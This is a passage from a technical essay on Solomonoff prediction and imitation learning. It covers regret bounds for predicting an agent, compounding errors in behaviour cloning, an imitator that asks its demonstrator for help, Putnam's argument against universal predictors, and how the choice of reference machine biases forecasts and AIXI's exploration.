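Rescaling never lowers a probability, so the regret bound still holds.

Suppose that μ really does generate the data. At some moment the true probability of a 1 is y, and the normalised M gives it probability z. On average, M then loses more than μ by an amount that statisticians call the relative entropy, and a standard inequality puts a floor under it:

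$$2(y-z)^2 \;\le\; y\ln\frac{y}{z} + (1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-z}$$

The right side uses natural logarithms, in which one bit is ln 2, or about 0.693. Added up over all time, the expected excess loss is at most K(μ) bits, or K(μ) ln 2 in these units. Dividing by two gives Solomonoff's bound, again up to a constant c that depends on the reference machine:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Big[\big(M_{\text{norm}}(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu) + c$$

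Some papers give the limit as K(μ) ln 2, without the factor of 1/2. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) omits the factor because it adds the squared error for a 0 to the squared error for a 1.

The expected total squared error over infinitely many forecasts is finite, so M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, that expected total is at most about 347, which allows about 34,700 forecasts to be wrong by 0.1 or more.

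A limit on an average still allows rare, very large errors. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) reports that these are very unlikely. For a closely related measure of error, the chance that the total exceeds its limit by more than c is at most e^(−c/2), which is about 1 in 22,000 when c is 20.

### A 1,000-bit agent

Suppose the source is an agent that always acts the same way in the same circumstances, and its actions form a string of bits. Leaving its inputs aside for now, suppose the shortest program for this agent is 1,000 bits long. The program predicts every action with certainty and loses nothing, so M loses at most 1,000 bits in total. M loses more than one bit each time it gives the true next bit a probability below 1/2, so this can happen at most 1,000 times, however long the agent acts.

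Each time M gives the true bit a probability below 0.5, the remaining weight falls by more than half. The agent's own program always fits the data, so the remaining weight never falls below 2 to the power of −1,000. This can therefore happen at most 1,000 times, the same limit as before. The limit is higher for stricter standards. M can give the true bit a probability below 0.9 up to 6,578 times, and below 0.99 up to about 69,000 times.

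Chernov and colleagues think this is the best bound one can expect for bits, since an observer learns at most one bit about the agent from each. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* extends Solomonoff's squared-error bound to any finite set of symbols, so it applies equally well to chess moves.

An agent that acts partly at random will cause errors even for an observer who knows its exact probabilities. Suppose this informed observer guesses each bit at random according to those probabilities, and a second observer does the same using M's forecasts. Hutter proves that the second observer will make fewer than H + √(2EH) extra errors, where E is the informed observer's number of errors and H is at most about K(μ) ln 2. For a 1,000-bit agent and a million errors by the informed observer, the limit is about 38,000 extra errors, or 3.8 per cent.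 This percentage keeps falling as the record grows.

### An agent too complex for its record

Anna's fifty games contain two thousand decisions. If she has about 32 legal moves each time, someone who guesses blindly loses five bits per move, or 10,000 bits in all. Suppose the shortest program for Anna's policy is a million bits long. The bound then allows M to lose a million bits on the record, a hundred times as many as blind guessing. It also allows a million bad forecasts, so M could be wrong about all two thousand moves without contradicting the theorem.

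Real people may be far more complex than this. With Landauer's estimate of 10^9 bits for a person's memory, the bound would allow a bad forecast every second for almost 32 years.

An empty guarantee does not mean that M predicts Anna badly. The regret bound applies to every source in the mixture at once, including those that describe her only roughly. Up to a constant,

$$-\log_2 M(x) \;\le\; \min_{\nu}\,\big[\,K(\nu) - \log_2 \nu(x)\,\big]$$

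Suppose a 2,000-bit program captures Anna's favourite openings and her dislike of exchanging queens, and loses an average of two bits per move, or 4,000 bits over the whole record. M then loses at most 2,000 + 4,000 = 6,000 bits, which is much better than blind guessing. M can predict this well without having learned more about Anna than the short program contains, so good forecasts are poor evidence that M has found the million-bit policy.

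Two thousand bits would probably be too few if the program also had to contain the rules of chess. Hutter suggests giving the reference machine all background knowledge on an extra input tape, which replaces K(μ) in the bound with the complexity of μ conditional on that knowledge. This never makes the bound worse, apart from the usual constant.

### When the errors come

Even when the bound is small compared with the length of the record, it limits only the total prediction error. Hutter points out that after a fixed number of observations, it gives no guarantee about the error on the next one.

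Chernov and colleagues analyse a sequence of l zeros followed by endless ones, which could represent a trader who deals honestly l times and cheats every time after that. A program for the trader needs to contain little besides the number l, so its length is about K(l). After l honest deals, M assigns the first fraud a probability of 2 to the power of −K(l), up to a constant factor. Most numbers near a million have a complexity of at least about 20 bits, so for a typical l of that size the probability is roughly one in a million or lower. After a million accurate forecasts, this one failure accounts for almost all the loss that the theorem allows.

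Hutter shows that after n identical observations, M's probability of a change jumps when n is much simpler than other numbers of about the same size. For example, M would give the trader a higher chance of cheating after 2^20 (1,048,576) deals than after a typical number of deals of that size. Hutter does not find this completely absurd, since people expected software to fail on 1 January 2000. The limit on the total loss also means that such jumps can't be large very often.

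A record can reduce the errors still to come. After a record x of l observations, according to Chernov and colleagues, the expected excess loss from then on is at most

$$K(\mu \mid x) + K(l)$$

bits, up to a constant. Hutter gives the example of a source that shows the same picture over and over. If the picture has a complexity of a million bits, the original bound allows almost a million errors, which he calls useless. But after one showing the record contains the whole picture, K(μ | x) is tiny, and only a few errors can remain.

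To apply this result to an agent, the observer would have to know how much of the agent's program the record has already revealed. That is difficult because a record of a million honest deals fits a trader who will never cheat and one who will cheat tomorrow equally well.

M also doesn't need to find the agent's program to forecast well, as programs B and D in the toy case showed. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) distinguish prediction from the search for an explanation by what the loss depends on. If it depends only on the predicted symbols, they write, the program a predicting agent chooses represents the prediction and is "not really a hypothesis". An observer who wants the true program needs a loss that depends on which program is chosen, and Solomonoff's bound does not cover such a loss.

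Chernov and colleagues note that M's weight for the true source can stay low even when the record contains nearly all the information needed to describe that source. Someone who is told that the trader is about to start cheating can read l from the length of the record. M includes no such hint, so its weight for this trader is still only about 2^(−K(l)).

Solomonoff's bound also leaves out errors about situations that never arise, such as Anna's games with Black.

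### Inputs that follow no law

Agents respond to what they see and hear, so a record of an agent normally alternates between inputs and actions. The simplest approach is to treat the whole record as one string and use M to predict all of it. According to Meulemans and colleagues, the forecasts converge if the hypotheses include the true law for actions and inputs together, a condition known as a grain of truth. The law need not stay the same over time. It can describe a person who learns and ages, because the program can include how that person changes.

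But the bound now depends on the complexity of the agent and its world together. If a 1,000-bit agent lives in a world of ten million bits, the bound allows about 10,001,000 bad forecasts, and all of them could be about the agent's actions. If the inputs follow no computable law, there is no bound.

The observer can avoid this by using policies as hypotheses, as the imitation learner of Cohen and colleagues does, and predicting only the agent's actions. The regret proof still works with the inputs held fixed, because leaving out terms makes the sum smaller whatever the inputs are. Chernov and colleagues remark that Solomonoff's bound holds unchanged when every distribution depends on outside information in this way. The observer then makes at most 1,000 bad forecasts about a deterministic agent with a 1,000-bit policy, even if no program could describe the source of the agent's inputs.

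This approach requires someone to tell the learner which symbols are inputs. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) settled whether M could work this out alone from a single unmarked string, a question that experts had failed to answer for six years. One example is a string whose odd bits are arbitrary and whose even bits each copy the bit before, like a record of an agent that repeats everything it hears. A child would soon predict the even bits, but the usual theorems do not apply because the string as a whole may follow no computable law. A more practical example is a string of images of handwritten characters, each followed by the correct letter. A fairly simple rule gives the letter for each image, even though there may be no simple law for which images arrive.

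The normalised M provably comes to predict the regular part of a sequence. Suppose a computable rule sometimes predicts the next bit and sometimes makes no prediction. If it predicts infinitely often and is always right, the probability that the normalised M assigns to the bits it predicts converges to 1. The theorem doesn't cover the other bits.

The proof concerns programs that print the true history and then break the rule. The first break marks a stopping point, so each of these programs can serve as a complete description of one finite string. By a theorem of Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, the share of M's weight that comes from descriptions stopping at the current point goes to zero as an infinite sequence continues. The probability that M gives to breaking the rule therefore also goes to zero.

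Without normalisation, M can fail to converge even on the copying pattern. M assigns some probability to the string ending, and Lattimore and colleagues construct the odd bits so that almost all of M's remaining weight is repeatedly on programs that print nothing more. In the doubled string, the probability of the correct even bit then repeatedly drops below 1 by an amount that does not shrink to zero. This was surprising because earlier results about M had not depended on normalisation. The practical effect is small. Normalising does not change which bit is more probable, so an observer who only wants the likelier bit will eventually get the right answer from either version.

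This result is weaker than the one for a mixture of policies. Lattimore and colleagues could not show how quickly the forecasts improve, and they left open whether the total error on the predicted bits is at most about the complexity of the rule. Their theorem also covers only actions fully determined by the history, which excludes an agent that copies its input nine times out of ten. An observer who can tell inputs from actions should therefore use policies as hypotheses, because this gives a definite limit on the errors and allows for randomness in the actions.

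### When no program describes the agent

The convergence theorems assume that some program can compute the true probabilities. For a record of actions alone, these are the agent's own probabilities, and for a mixture of policies, they are given by the agent's policy. Hutter considers the assumption safe because a physical system that violated it would refute the Church–Turing thesis, taken here as the claim that nature does nothing a Turing machine could not compute. Sterkenburg replies that it is still a restrictive assumption about the world and hard to evaluate.

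M would never learn to predict an agent that knew M's forecasts and always took whichever of two actions had the lower probability under M. Its log loss would be at least one bit for every action. No program could run this agent, because no program can compute M's forecasts exactly.

The regret bound still holds here, because it holds on every sequence. A rule that gives both actions a probability of 1/2 loses exactly one bit on each action, and a very short program can compute it. M therefore loses at most a constant number of bits more than this rule, however long the agent keeps acting against M's predictions. Sterkenburg cautions, however, that M need not converge on every sequence on which some predictor in the mixture converges.

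Many incomputable agents are easier to predict. Suppose an agent cooperates with a fixed probability whose digits no program can print. A simple computable method can estimate the probability from the actions so far. Over n actions, it loses only about ½ log₂ n bits more than an observer who knows the exact value, or about 10 bits for a million actions. Hutter proves that M's total loss exceeds that of any such method by at most a constant, whether or not the true source is computable. M's average loss per action therefore depends on whether some computable method predicts the agent well.

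## Theorems about acting as the agent would

Solomonoff's error bound covers only positions Anna reaches herself, but a program that plays in her place also has to handle positions its own errors lead to.

### How errors compound

The copy that finds Anna's move 98 times in 100 in positions from her own games would get an average of 0.8 moves wrong when forecasting her play over a forty-move game. If it plays in her place, the worst case is that every move after its first error is also wrong, and it then gets about 13 moves wrong on average.

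Cohen and colleagues cite a general limit that Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010. If an imitator's error rate is ε in the situations its demonstrator reaches, it makes at most about T²ε errors when it acts alone for T steps. The square appears because the imitator has T chances to make its first error, which can spoil up to T later actions. Ross and Bagnell also found a training method that lowers the limit to about Tε when the imitator can recover from a wrong action. The 2025 paper *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* gives a practical example of compounding errors in which a self-driving car slowly drifts off the road.

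The square is avoidable in some cases without more help from the demonstrator. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) observes that Anna and her copy meet the same positions until they first disagree. Against the same opponents, the chance that they disagree somewhere in a game is therefore the same whichever of them is playing, 55 per cent in the example. Training the copy with log loss on whole games provably keeps this chance low, provided that Anna's policy is among the candidates and there are enough games. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, errors can compound again if her policy is not among them.

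### Mistaking an action for evidence

Even a perfect predictor can fail as a copy if the original agent knew something the copy does not. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so an observer who sees the expert open box 1 can safely conclude that the prize is there.

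The copy doesn't know where the prize is. It assigns probability 1/2 to each box being the expert's choice, then picks at random and gets box 1. If it then reasons as it did when watching the expert, its confidence that the prize is in box 1 rises from 1/2 to 1, although it has learned nothing about the boxes.

A second example from the same paper has five levers. The best one pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which is best and pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the copy begins with no idea which lever is best, pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. Its confidence that lever 3 is the best then depends on how it treats its own pull.

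| How the copy treats its pull | Before | After pulling lever 3 | After winning nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence, like an expert's pull | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| As its own choice | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

In the first row, the copy ends up more confident in lever 3 after a failure than it was at the start. The two rows come from two ways of updating beliefs about a hidden fact θ after an action a and an outcome o:

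$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The second formula leaves out the probability that the expert would have taken the action. The "do" marks the action as an intervention, which is imposed from outside and so isn't evidence of what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for twenty rounds. Two of the three copies that treated their own pulls as evidence mostly pulled a wrong lever, while the three that treated them as interventions all ended up mostly pulling the best one.

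This problem disappears if the copy can see everything that guided the agent, and it is small if the copy's observations soon reveal the hidden fact. But people often act on private information. Suppose Anna's coach tells her before some games that her opponent is weak in endgames, and she then exchanges queens early. A copy that happens to exchange queens early could conclude from its own move that its opponent is weak in endgames, and play on confidently even though no coach has told it so.

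One remedy is to let the copy act and have the expert say what they would have done in the same situation. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) describes this approach, and *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) similarly finds that retraining a predictor without the expert's hidden information removes the false inferences. Ortega and colleagues called the general problem open when the learner has only a fixed record and no expert to ask. More data of the same kind would not solve it, because once the copy departs from a recorded game, another game that begins with the copy's move may come from a day when Anna had different information. The learner needs assumptions about what the hidden information could be. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), later methods make such assumptions,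 for example that the hidden information stays the same throughout an episode.

### A copy that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues proved what they describe as the first formal results for an imitator whose environment never restarts. Their learner updates its weights only on actions the demonstrator chose, so it never treats its own actions as evidence. When the leading policies disagree, it may ask the demonstrator to act in its place.

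The learner uses a number α between 0 and 1 to decide which policies count as leading. It ranks all policies by current weight and keeps a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and everything ranked above it. For example, if α is 0.05 and three policies for Anna have weights 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the learner keeps the first two, A and B, and ignores the third.

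The copy then makes each possible move with the lowest probability that any leading policy gives that move. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the copy asks Anna with the remaining probability.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advance a pawn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Exchange queens | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask Anna to move | | | 0.3 |

The copy will not exchange queens on its own initiative here, because policy B rules it out. If the copy asks, Anna may still exchange them.

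Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step, w the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy and |A| the number of possible actions. The first theorem limits the expected sum of the cubes of θ over an endless life:

$$\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\Big] \;\le\; |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

The copy must therefore ask less and less often, but it need not stop. If θ fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, its cubes would add up to about 2.6, and the copy would still ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

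The second theorem gives a probability of at least 1 − α/w that the true policy is always among the leading ones. While it is, the minimum can't exceed the true probability of an action. The copy therefore chooses each action itself with at most the probability that the demonstrator would. Asking adds θ times the demonstrator's probability, which gives

$$P_{\text{copy}}(a) \;\le\; (1+\theta)\,P_{\text{demonstrator}}(a)$$

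Multiplying these factors over a whole course of events gives a limit on how much more likely the copy can make it. For example, if the values of θ add up to at most 5 whatever happens, no event becomes more than about 148 times as likely (e⁵). An event with a one in a million chance when Anna acts would have at most about a 1 in 6,700 chance when the copy acts, and anything she would never do would still have a probability of zero.

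The general theorem is weaker because the limit on asking holds only on average, and a rare event may occur in exactly the histories where the copy asks unusually often. Its bound still goes to zero as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator, but only as fast as one over the cube of the logarithm of that probability. The theorem covers events of any severity, whereas earlier results assumed a limit on how bad an outcome could be.

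Cohen and colleagues also simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each client wants a particular mix of features, such as vegetarian food or a Michelin star, and leaves if the recommendations clearly come from a different mix. The learner began with 531,441 possible policies. It queried the agent an average of about 487 times over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

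If those policies start with equal weights, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the learner did far better than the proof guarantees. The limit is much larger for a person. If Anna has a 1,000-bit policy, w is 2 to the power of −1,000. With α set about a thousand times lower and 32 possible moves, the limit is about 10¹²¹⁶, whereas the corresponding regret bound for prediction was only 1,000 bits. The result about unlikely events then gives no useful bound for anything Anna might do with a probability large enough to matter in practice, though it still covers things she would never do.

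In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced the theorem, Christiano explained why the number of questions can grow so fast. Suppose that many candidate policies are equally likely, and that at each decision only one of the wrong ones disagrees with the rest. Each answer then eliminates one candidate, so the copy may have to ask as many questions as there are candidates, which is hopeless if there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. He put the prior probability of a correct model of a human demonstrator far lower than one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, probably below 2^(−10¹⁴). Cohen conceded that his bound was no better than this, but thought such a case absurd as a description of early learning. If half the candidates disagreed each time, about 1,000 answers would be enough for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. That seems right for most ordinary differences between people, but policies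 that differ only in rare circumstances would still be slow to separate.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The demonstrator's policy is among the candidates. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic, since a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person.
- The demonstrator can take over at any step, however long the copy runs.
- Someone has set α well below the prior weight of the true policy, which nobody knows. The authors have no general method for estimating it.
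- A policy depends only on the history that the copy can also see. Fresh private advice from Anna's coach would break this assumption.
- For the result about unlikely events, the world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. An opponent who plays differently against a machine would break this one.

In return, the world can be arbitrarily complicated, and the demonstrator can change over time. Later work still requires help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) aims to make both the average shortfall in reward and the rate of asking go to zero in a world without restarts, but its learner also needs a mentor who can answer at every step.

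### One model for everything that happens

A copy could also learn from demonstrations that simply appear in what it observes. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, builds such an agent from a single universal mixture. Each hypothesis is a program that generates a whole history, including both the agent's actions and the world's responses. The weight of program p after a history depends only on how well it predicted the observations:

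$$w(p \mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; w(p)\prod_k p(o_k \mid \text{earlier history},\,a_k)$$

The agent's own actions appear in this formula only as conditions. The agent draws its next action from the weighted mixture of what the programs would do. Unlike AIXI, it does not try to maximize reward, which Ortega treats as just one kind of observation.

Leaving out the agent's own actions creates a difficulty, because two programs can agree on every observation so far and disagree about what to do next. Suppose the agent watches Anna play a thousand games and then has to move for the first time. Two programs could both reproduce every move she made, but on the agent's turn one continues to play like her and the other plays nonsense.

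Ortega solves this with a random gate. Imagine an endless series of positions in which a coin decides whether Anna moves or the agent has to move in her place. The agent must form its answer in the same way in either case, without knowing how the coin has landed. Its expected error is then the same before both kinds of turn. If the agent has to move with probability ρ each time, its total expected error on its own turns is

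$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

times the total on Anna's turns. The ordinary regret bound limits the total on her turns, since those moves are observations.

Suppose one 1,000-bit program generates the moves of both Anna and her opponents, and all her moves are deterministic. If a fair coin decides whether Anna or the agent moves, the agent is expected to make at most 693 moves that differ from hers. If the agent moves nine times out of ten, the limit is about 6,200. Both limits are far below 10¹²¹⁶, and they apply to positions that the agent's own moves helped to create. Anna sometimes takes over in those positions, so the agent also sees how she would continue after its mistakes.

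The guarantee extends to new situations. Ortega constructs a world that keeps presenting new questions and repeating old ones. For any computable rule that gives one answer to each question, the agent makes only finitely many mistakes. So from some point on it answers even new questions correctly, which it could not do by memorising. The theorem gives no way to tell when that point has arrived.

The proof requires a computable world and a gate that doesn't favour particular answers. If Anna's moves appeared only when they were good, the agent would learn to play better than she does. The agent must also be unable to tell in advance whether it is about to watch or act. Ortega states that the theorem doesn't guarantee safety or high reward, and just one of the 693 permitted errors could do great harm. Cohen and colleagues' learner asks far more questions because it tries to avoid harmful actions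 from the beginning.

### When nobody can answer

Both theorems need demonstrations to continue. If the record is closed, ρ in the gate model becomes 1 as soon as the record ends, so the ratio ρ/(1 − ρ) is infinite and the bound becomes vacuous. The agent could also tell that the demonstrations had ended, so it would lose the protection against programs that change their behaviour at that moment.

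A record can give the learner that asks a head start. Cohen and colleagues suggest beginning with a run of demonstrations and treating the resulting weights as a new prior. Anna's fifty games could rule out a vast number of policies this way. But if the remaining policies differ only in how she plays Black, the copy will need to ask her as soon as it plays Black. If she has died, it has to use its prior instead.

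Dividing the copy's remaining probabilities by their sum would ensure that it never asks. In the table above, this raises castling from 0.5 to about 0.71, slightly more than either policy gave it. Each such step can make an event up to 1/0.7 times as likely as it would be under Anna. Over forty moves with the same level of disagreement, the upper limit on the combined factor is about 1.6 million. Without answers, the disagreement need not shrink. The copy could instead refuse to act whenever the leading policies disagree, which would be a sensible use of the rule, but in a chess game it would lose on time.

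The result of Foster and colleagues suits a closed record better because it needs no further answers. It requires n separate games and a finite set of candidate policies that includes Anna's. If her score in a game lies between 0 and 1 and her moves are definite, then with probability at least 1 − δ her copy's average score falls short of hers by at most

$$\frac{8\,\ln(2N/\delta)}{n}$$

where N is the number of candidates. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates and δ at 0.05, fifty games give a limit of about 111, which is useless for a score that can't exceed 1. Bringing the limit down to 0.1 takes about 56,000 games. The copy may do well with far fewer, but this theorem can't promise it. If Anna acts partly at random, the general guarantee improves only with the square root of the number of games, so cutting the error to a tenth can take a hundred times as many.

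Even 56,000 games would support the copy only in games like those in the record, against similar opponents and from the same starting positions. Most of a person's life has no such repetitions. Anna had one childhood and made each important decision in circumstances that never recurred, so her life is closer to one long game than to thousands of separate ones. Splitting her life into days does not solve this, because what she did on one day depended on the days before.

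A short record can still produce a good copy if strong background knowledge leaves few plausible policies, and if those policies agree in the situations the copy will meet. With only 1,000 candidates, the limit in the same formula falls to 0.1 after about 850 games. The guarantee would then depend largely on how the candidates were chosen. If the list left out the way Anna really plays Black, we could not tell from a record of her games with White.

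## Incomputability and the choice of reference machine

The universal prior includes every program, so an observer who uses it seems not to need to choose candidates for Anna's policy. However, no computer can calculate the prior's forecasts exactly, and the weight it gives each program depends on the reference machine. Critics argue that this makes the convergence theorems much less useful to an observer with a real computer and a short record.

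### An agent that defeats a given predictor

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. As Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument, Putnam set two conditions for a universal method of prediction. The method should eventually detect every pattern that a program can generate, and a program should be able to carry it out. Putnam proved that no method can meet both conditions.

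The proof is short. Take any computable predictor p, and build an agent that runs p on its own past actions before it acts. The agent then does whatever p considers less likely:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(1 \mid x_{1:t}) < \tfrac{1}{2} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every action has a probability of at most 1/2 under p, so p loses at least one bit on every action. Because p is computable, so is this agent, unlike the one that always acted against M's forecasts. Its behaviour is therefore one of the patterns that p was supposed to detect.

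The winning behaviour can be very simple. Suppose p follows Laplace's rule, which gives the next 1 a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s ones in n actions. Its successive forecasts for a 1 are then 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7, and the agent plays 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. However long this alternation continues, Laplace's rule never gives the agent's next action a probability above 1/2. A better predictor would learn to predict the alternation, but another agent would defeat that predictor in the same way.

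### How complex a good predictor must be

The defeating agent's program needs to contain little besides p and a few instructions for reversing p's answer. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) uses this to derive a limit on all computable predictors. A 500-bit predictor, for example, fails on some agent whose program is slightly longer. A predictor that eventually stops making mistakes on each sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n.

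Legg constructs such a predictor by building in h, the number of programs of at most n bits that print for ever. To make a forecast, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed more symbols than the record contains. It then copies the next symbol from one whose output matches the record. For n = 1,000, writing down h takes about 1,021 bits, so the predictor is hardly more complex than it has to be.

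No general method can calculate h. Legg also proves that in any consistent formal system of mathematics, once n is large enough, nobody can prove that a specific program learns all sequences of complexity up to n. He estimates that this happens when n is around 1,000. If so, mathematicians could not prove that a given program would learn every agent up to a size much larger than the 1,000-bit agent discussed earlier.

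These results concern predictors that must learn every sequence up to some complexity, and individual agents may be far easier to learn. A trivial program can learn an agent that behaves erratically for years and then does the same thing every day. Legg also shows that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose nth symbol some program can compute in fewer than 2^n steps. It tries all programs of up to n bits, each for a limited time. A person does not need twice as long for each successive decision, so this predictor would eventually learn anyone whose actions formed a computable sequence. It would be useless in practice, because by the 300th action it would have to try more programs than there are atoms in the observable universe, and the theorem gives no bound on when its errors end.

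An agent that defeats this predictor must first run it, which takes even longer. Putnam's argument therefore rules out a perfect general method but gives no reason to think that people are unpredictable. The argument matters more when the agent can run the observer's program. Two predictors that model each other create further problems.

### Widening the class of hypotheses

A mixture of all computable predictors would meet Putnam's first condition but not the second, because no program can list exactly those predictors that always give an answer. If a program could list them, a program could also run the mixture, and an agent could then defeat the mixture.

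Solomonoff knew in 1964 that this mixture was incomputable. He and Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov who later made the theory rigorous, used a wider class of hypotheses that includes programs that may stop printing. A program can list all of these because it doesn't have to check whether each one will keep printing. Putnam's construction no longer works within this class, because an agent can't do the opposite of a forecast that is never made. The wider class corresponds to the semimeasures and includes M.

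A computer can approximate M(x) from below. It runs all programs in parallel and adds a program's weight to a running total when that program prints x. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x). But the forecast probability that the next bit is 1 is the ratio of M(x1) to M(x), and the estimates of both keep growing, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall. Suppose that after an hour the computer has found programs that print x with a total weight of 0.010, and that those which then print a 1 account for 0.008 of it. The forecast for a 1 is 0.8. If the computer finds another program the next day, with weight 0.010, that prints x and then a 0, the forecast drops to 0.4.

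Sterkenburg gives a simple proof that no method can approximate M's forecasts from below. If one existed, an agent could use it to play 1 until the rising estimate of the probability of another 1 passed 1/2, then play a single 0, and repeat this forever. The agent would be computable, so M's forecasts would have to converge on its actions. But M would give 1 a probability above 1/2 every time the agent played 0, so its forecasts could not converge.

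M's forecasts are therefore only limit-computable. A program can produce estimates that converge to the forecast, but the observer can never tell how close the latest estimate is, and the next one may be worse.

An observer who wants to use a forecast has to stop computing at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could decide, the observer has no method that anyone could follow. Sterkenburg also considers accepting every limit-computable predictor as legitimate, but the same argument then works one level up, with agents that can look up whether any given program will ever halt. He concludes that no universal method of prediction can exist.

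### Two machines and one trader

Even someone who could compute M would have to choose a reference machine. Suppose a trader has dealt honestly ten times, and an observer considers only programs that predict the trader will always be honest or will start cheating after a certain number of deals. The two machines below are invented for the example.

| Program | Length on machine N | Length on machine G |
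|---|---|---|
| Honest for ever | 3 bits | 23 bits |
| Honest for 10 deals, then cheats | 23 bits | 3 bits |
| Honest for 11 deals, then cheats | 25 bits | 5 bits |
| Honest for 12 deals, then cheats | 27 bits | 7 bits |
| Each further honest deal before cheating | 2 bits more | 2 bits more |

All these programs fit the ten deals. The chance of fraud in the next deal is about one in a million on machine N and 75 per cent on machine G, although both observers have seen the same record and followed Solomonoff's rule correctly.

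In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) makes the same point with a string of zeros. He calls a machine like N "natural" and one like G "gruesome". The second name alludes to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", which he defined as green if already observed and blue otherwise. Every green emerald observed so far is also grue, and to someone whose language treats "grue" as a basic word, "all emeralds are grue" may look simpler than "all emeralds are green". Similarly, a program's length depends on which operations its programming language treats as basic.

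If the trader stays honest, more deals bring the two observers together.

| Honest deals so far | Chance of fraud next, machine N | Chance of fraud next, machine G |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in a million | 75% |
| 15 | 1 in a billion | 75% |
| 19 | below 1 in a billion | 63% |
| 20 | below 1 in a billion | 43% |
| 22 | below 1 in a billion | 6% |
| 25 | below 1 in a billion | 0.1% |

The observer with machine G wrongly considers fraud more likely than not ten times in a row, then quickly lowers that probability. The mistakes add about 20 bits to this observer's total log loss, which is the extra length of the honest program on G. In general, if an interpreter of c bits lets G run N's programs, the total log loss of G's forecasts exceeds that of N's by at most c bits on any record.

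More data do not always help with identification or reproduction. In the toy case, program D could be shorter than program B on another reference machine, and no record would ever correct the resulting bias toward D. Two machines can also give different predictions about whether Anna changes her style with Black, and her games with White do not reduce that difference.

### Why a constant can be too large

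The constant in the invariance theorem matters little when the record is long compared with it. If the interpreter between two machines is 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes) long, their losses can differ by at most 0.01 bits per decision over ten million decisions. Over Anna's two thousand decisions, the limit is 50 bits per decision, well above the five-bit loss from guessing blindly. Hutter, who defends the theory, lists the prediction of short sequences among its weaknesses.

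The order of choices also matters. If someone fixes two machines and then lets the record grow, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks to zero. But Sterkenburg points out that if the machines are chosen after the record, the difference can be arbitrarily large. Someone can always design a machine that gives a particular record of Anna's games a low complexity, or that makes the record support a particular forecast.

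This weakens the claim that Solomonoff's theory justifies Ockham's preference for simplicity. Sterkenburg notes that the same family of priors can be obtained by assigning the semimeasures any computable positive weights, without mentioning program length. The regret proof requires only that every hypothesis have positive weight. The size of the weight still affects how quickly the observer learns, so a preference for simple hypotheses speeds up learning when the truth is simple in the observer's language, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will be.

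### Priors that stop AIXI from learning

A forecaster with a bad reference machine recovers because it receives the next observation whatever it predicted. AIXI may not recover, since its actions affect what it observes. Jan Leike and Hutter show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad reference machine can permanently stop AIXI from trying better actions.

Imagine a room where the left lever always pays 0.3 and the right lever always pays 1, the highest possible reward. To keep AIXI on the left lever, Leike and Hutter would add a special environment, ν. As long as AIXI pulls the left lever, ν behaves just as the ordinary universal mixture ξ predicts. If AIXI ever does anything else, ν pays nothing for the rest of time. The "dogmatic prior" gives this environment most of the weight:

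$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

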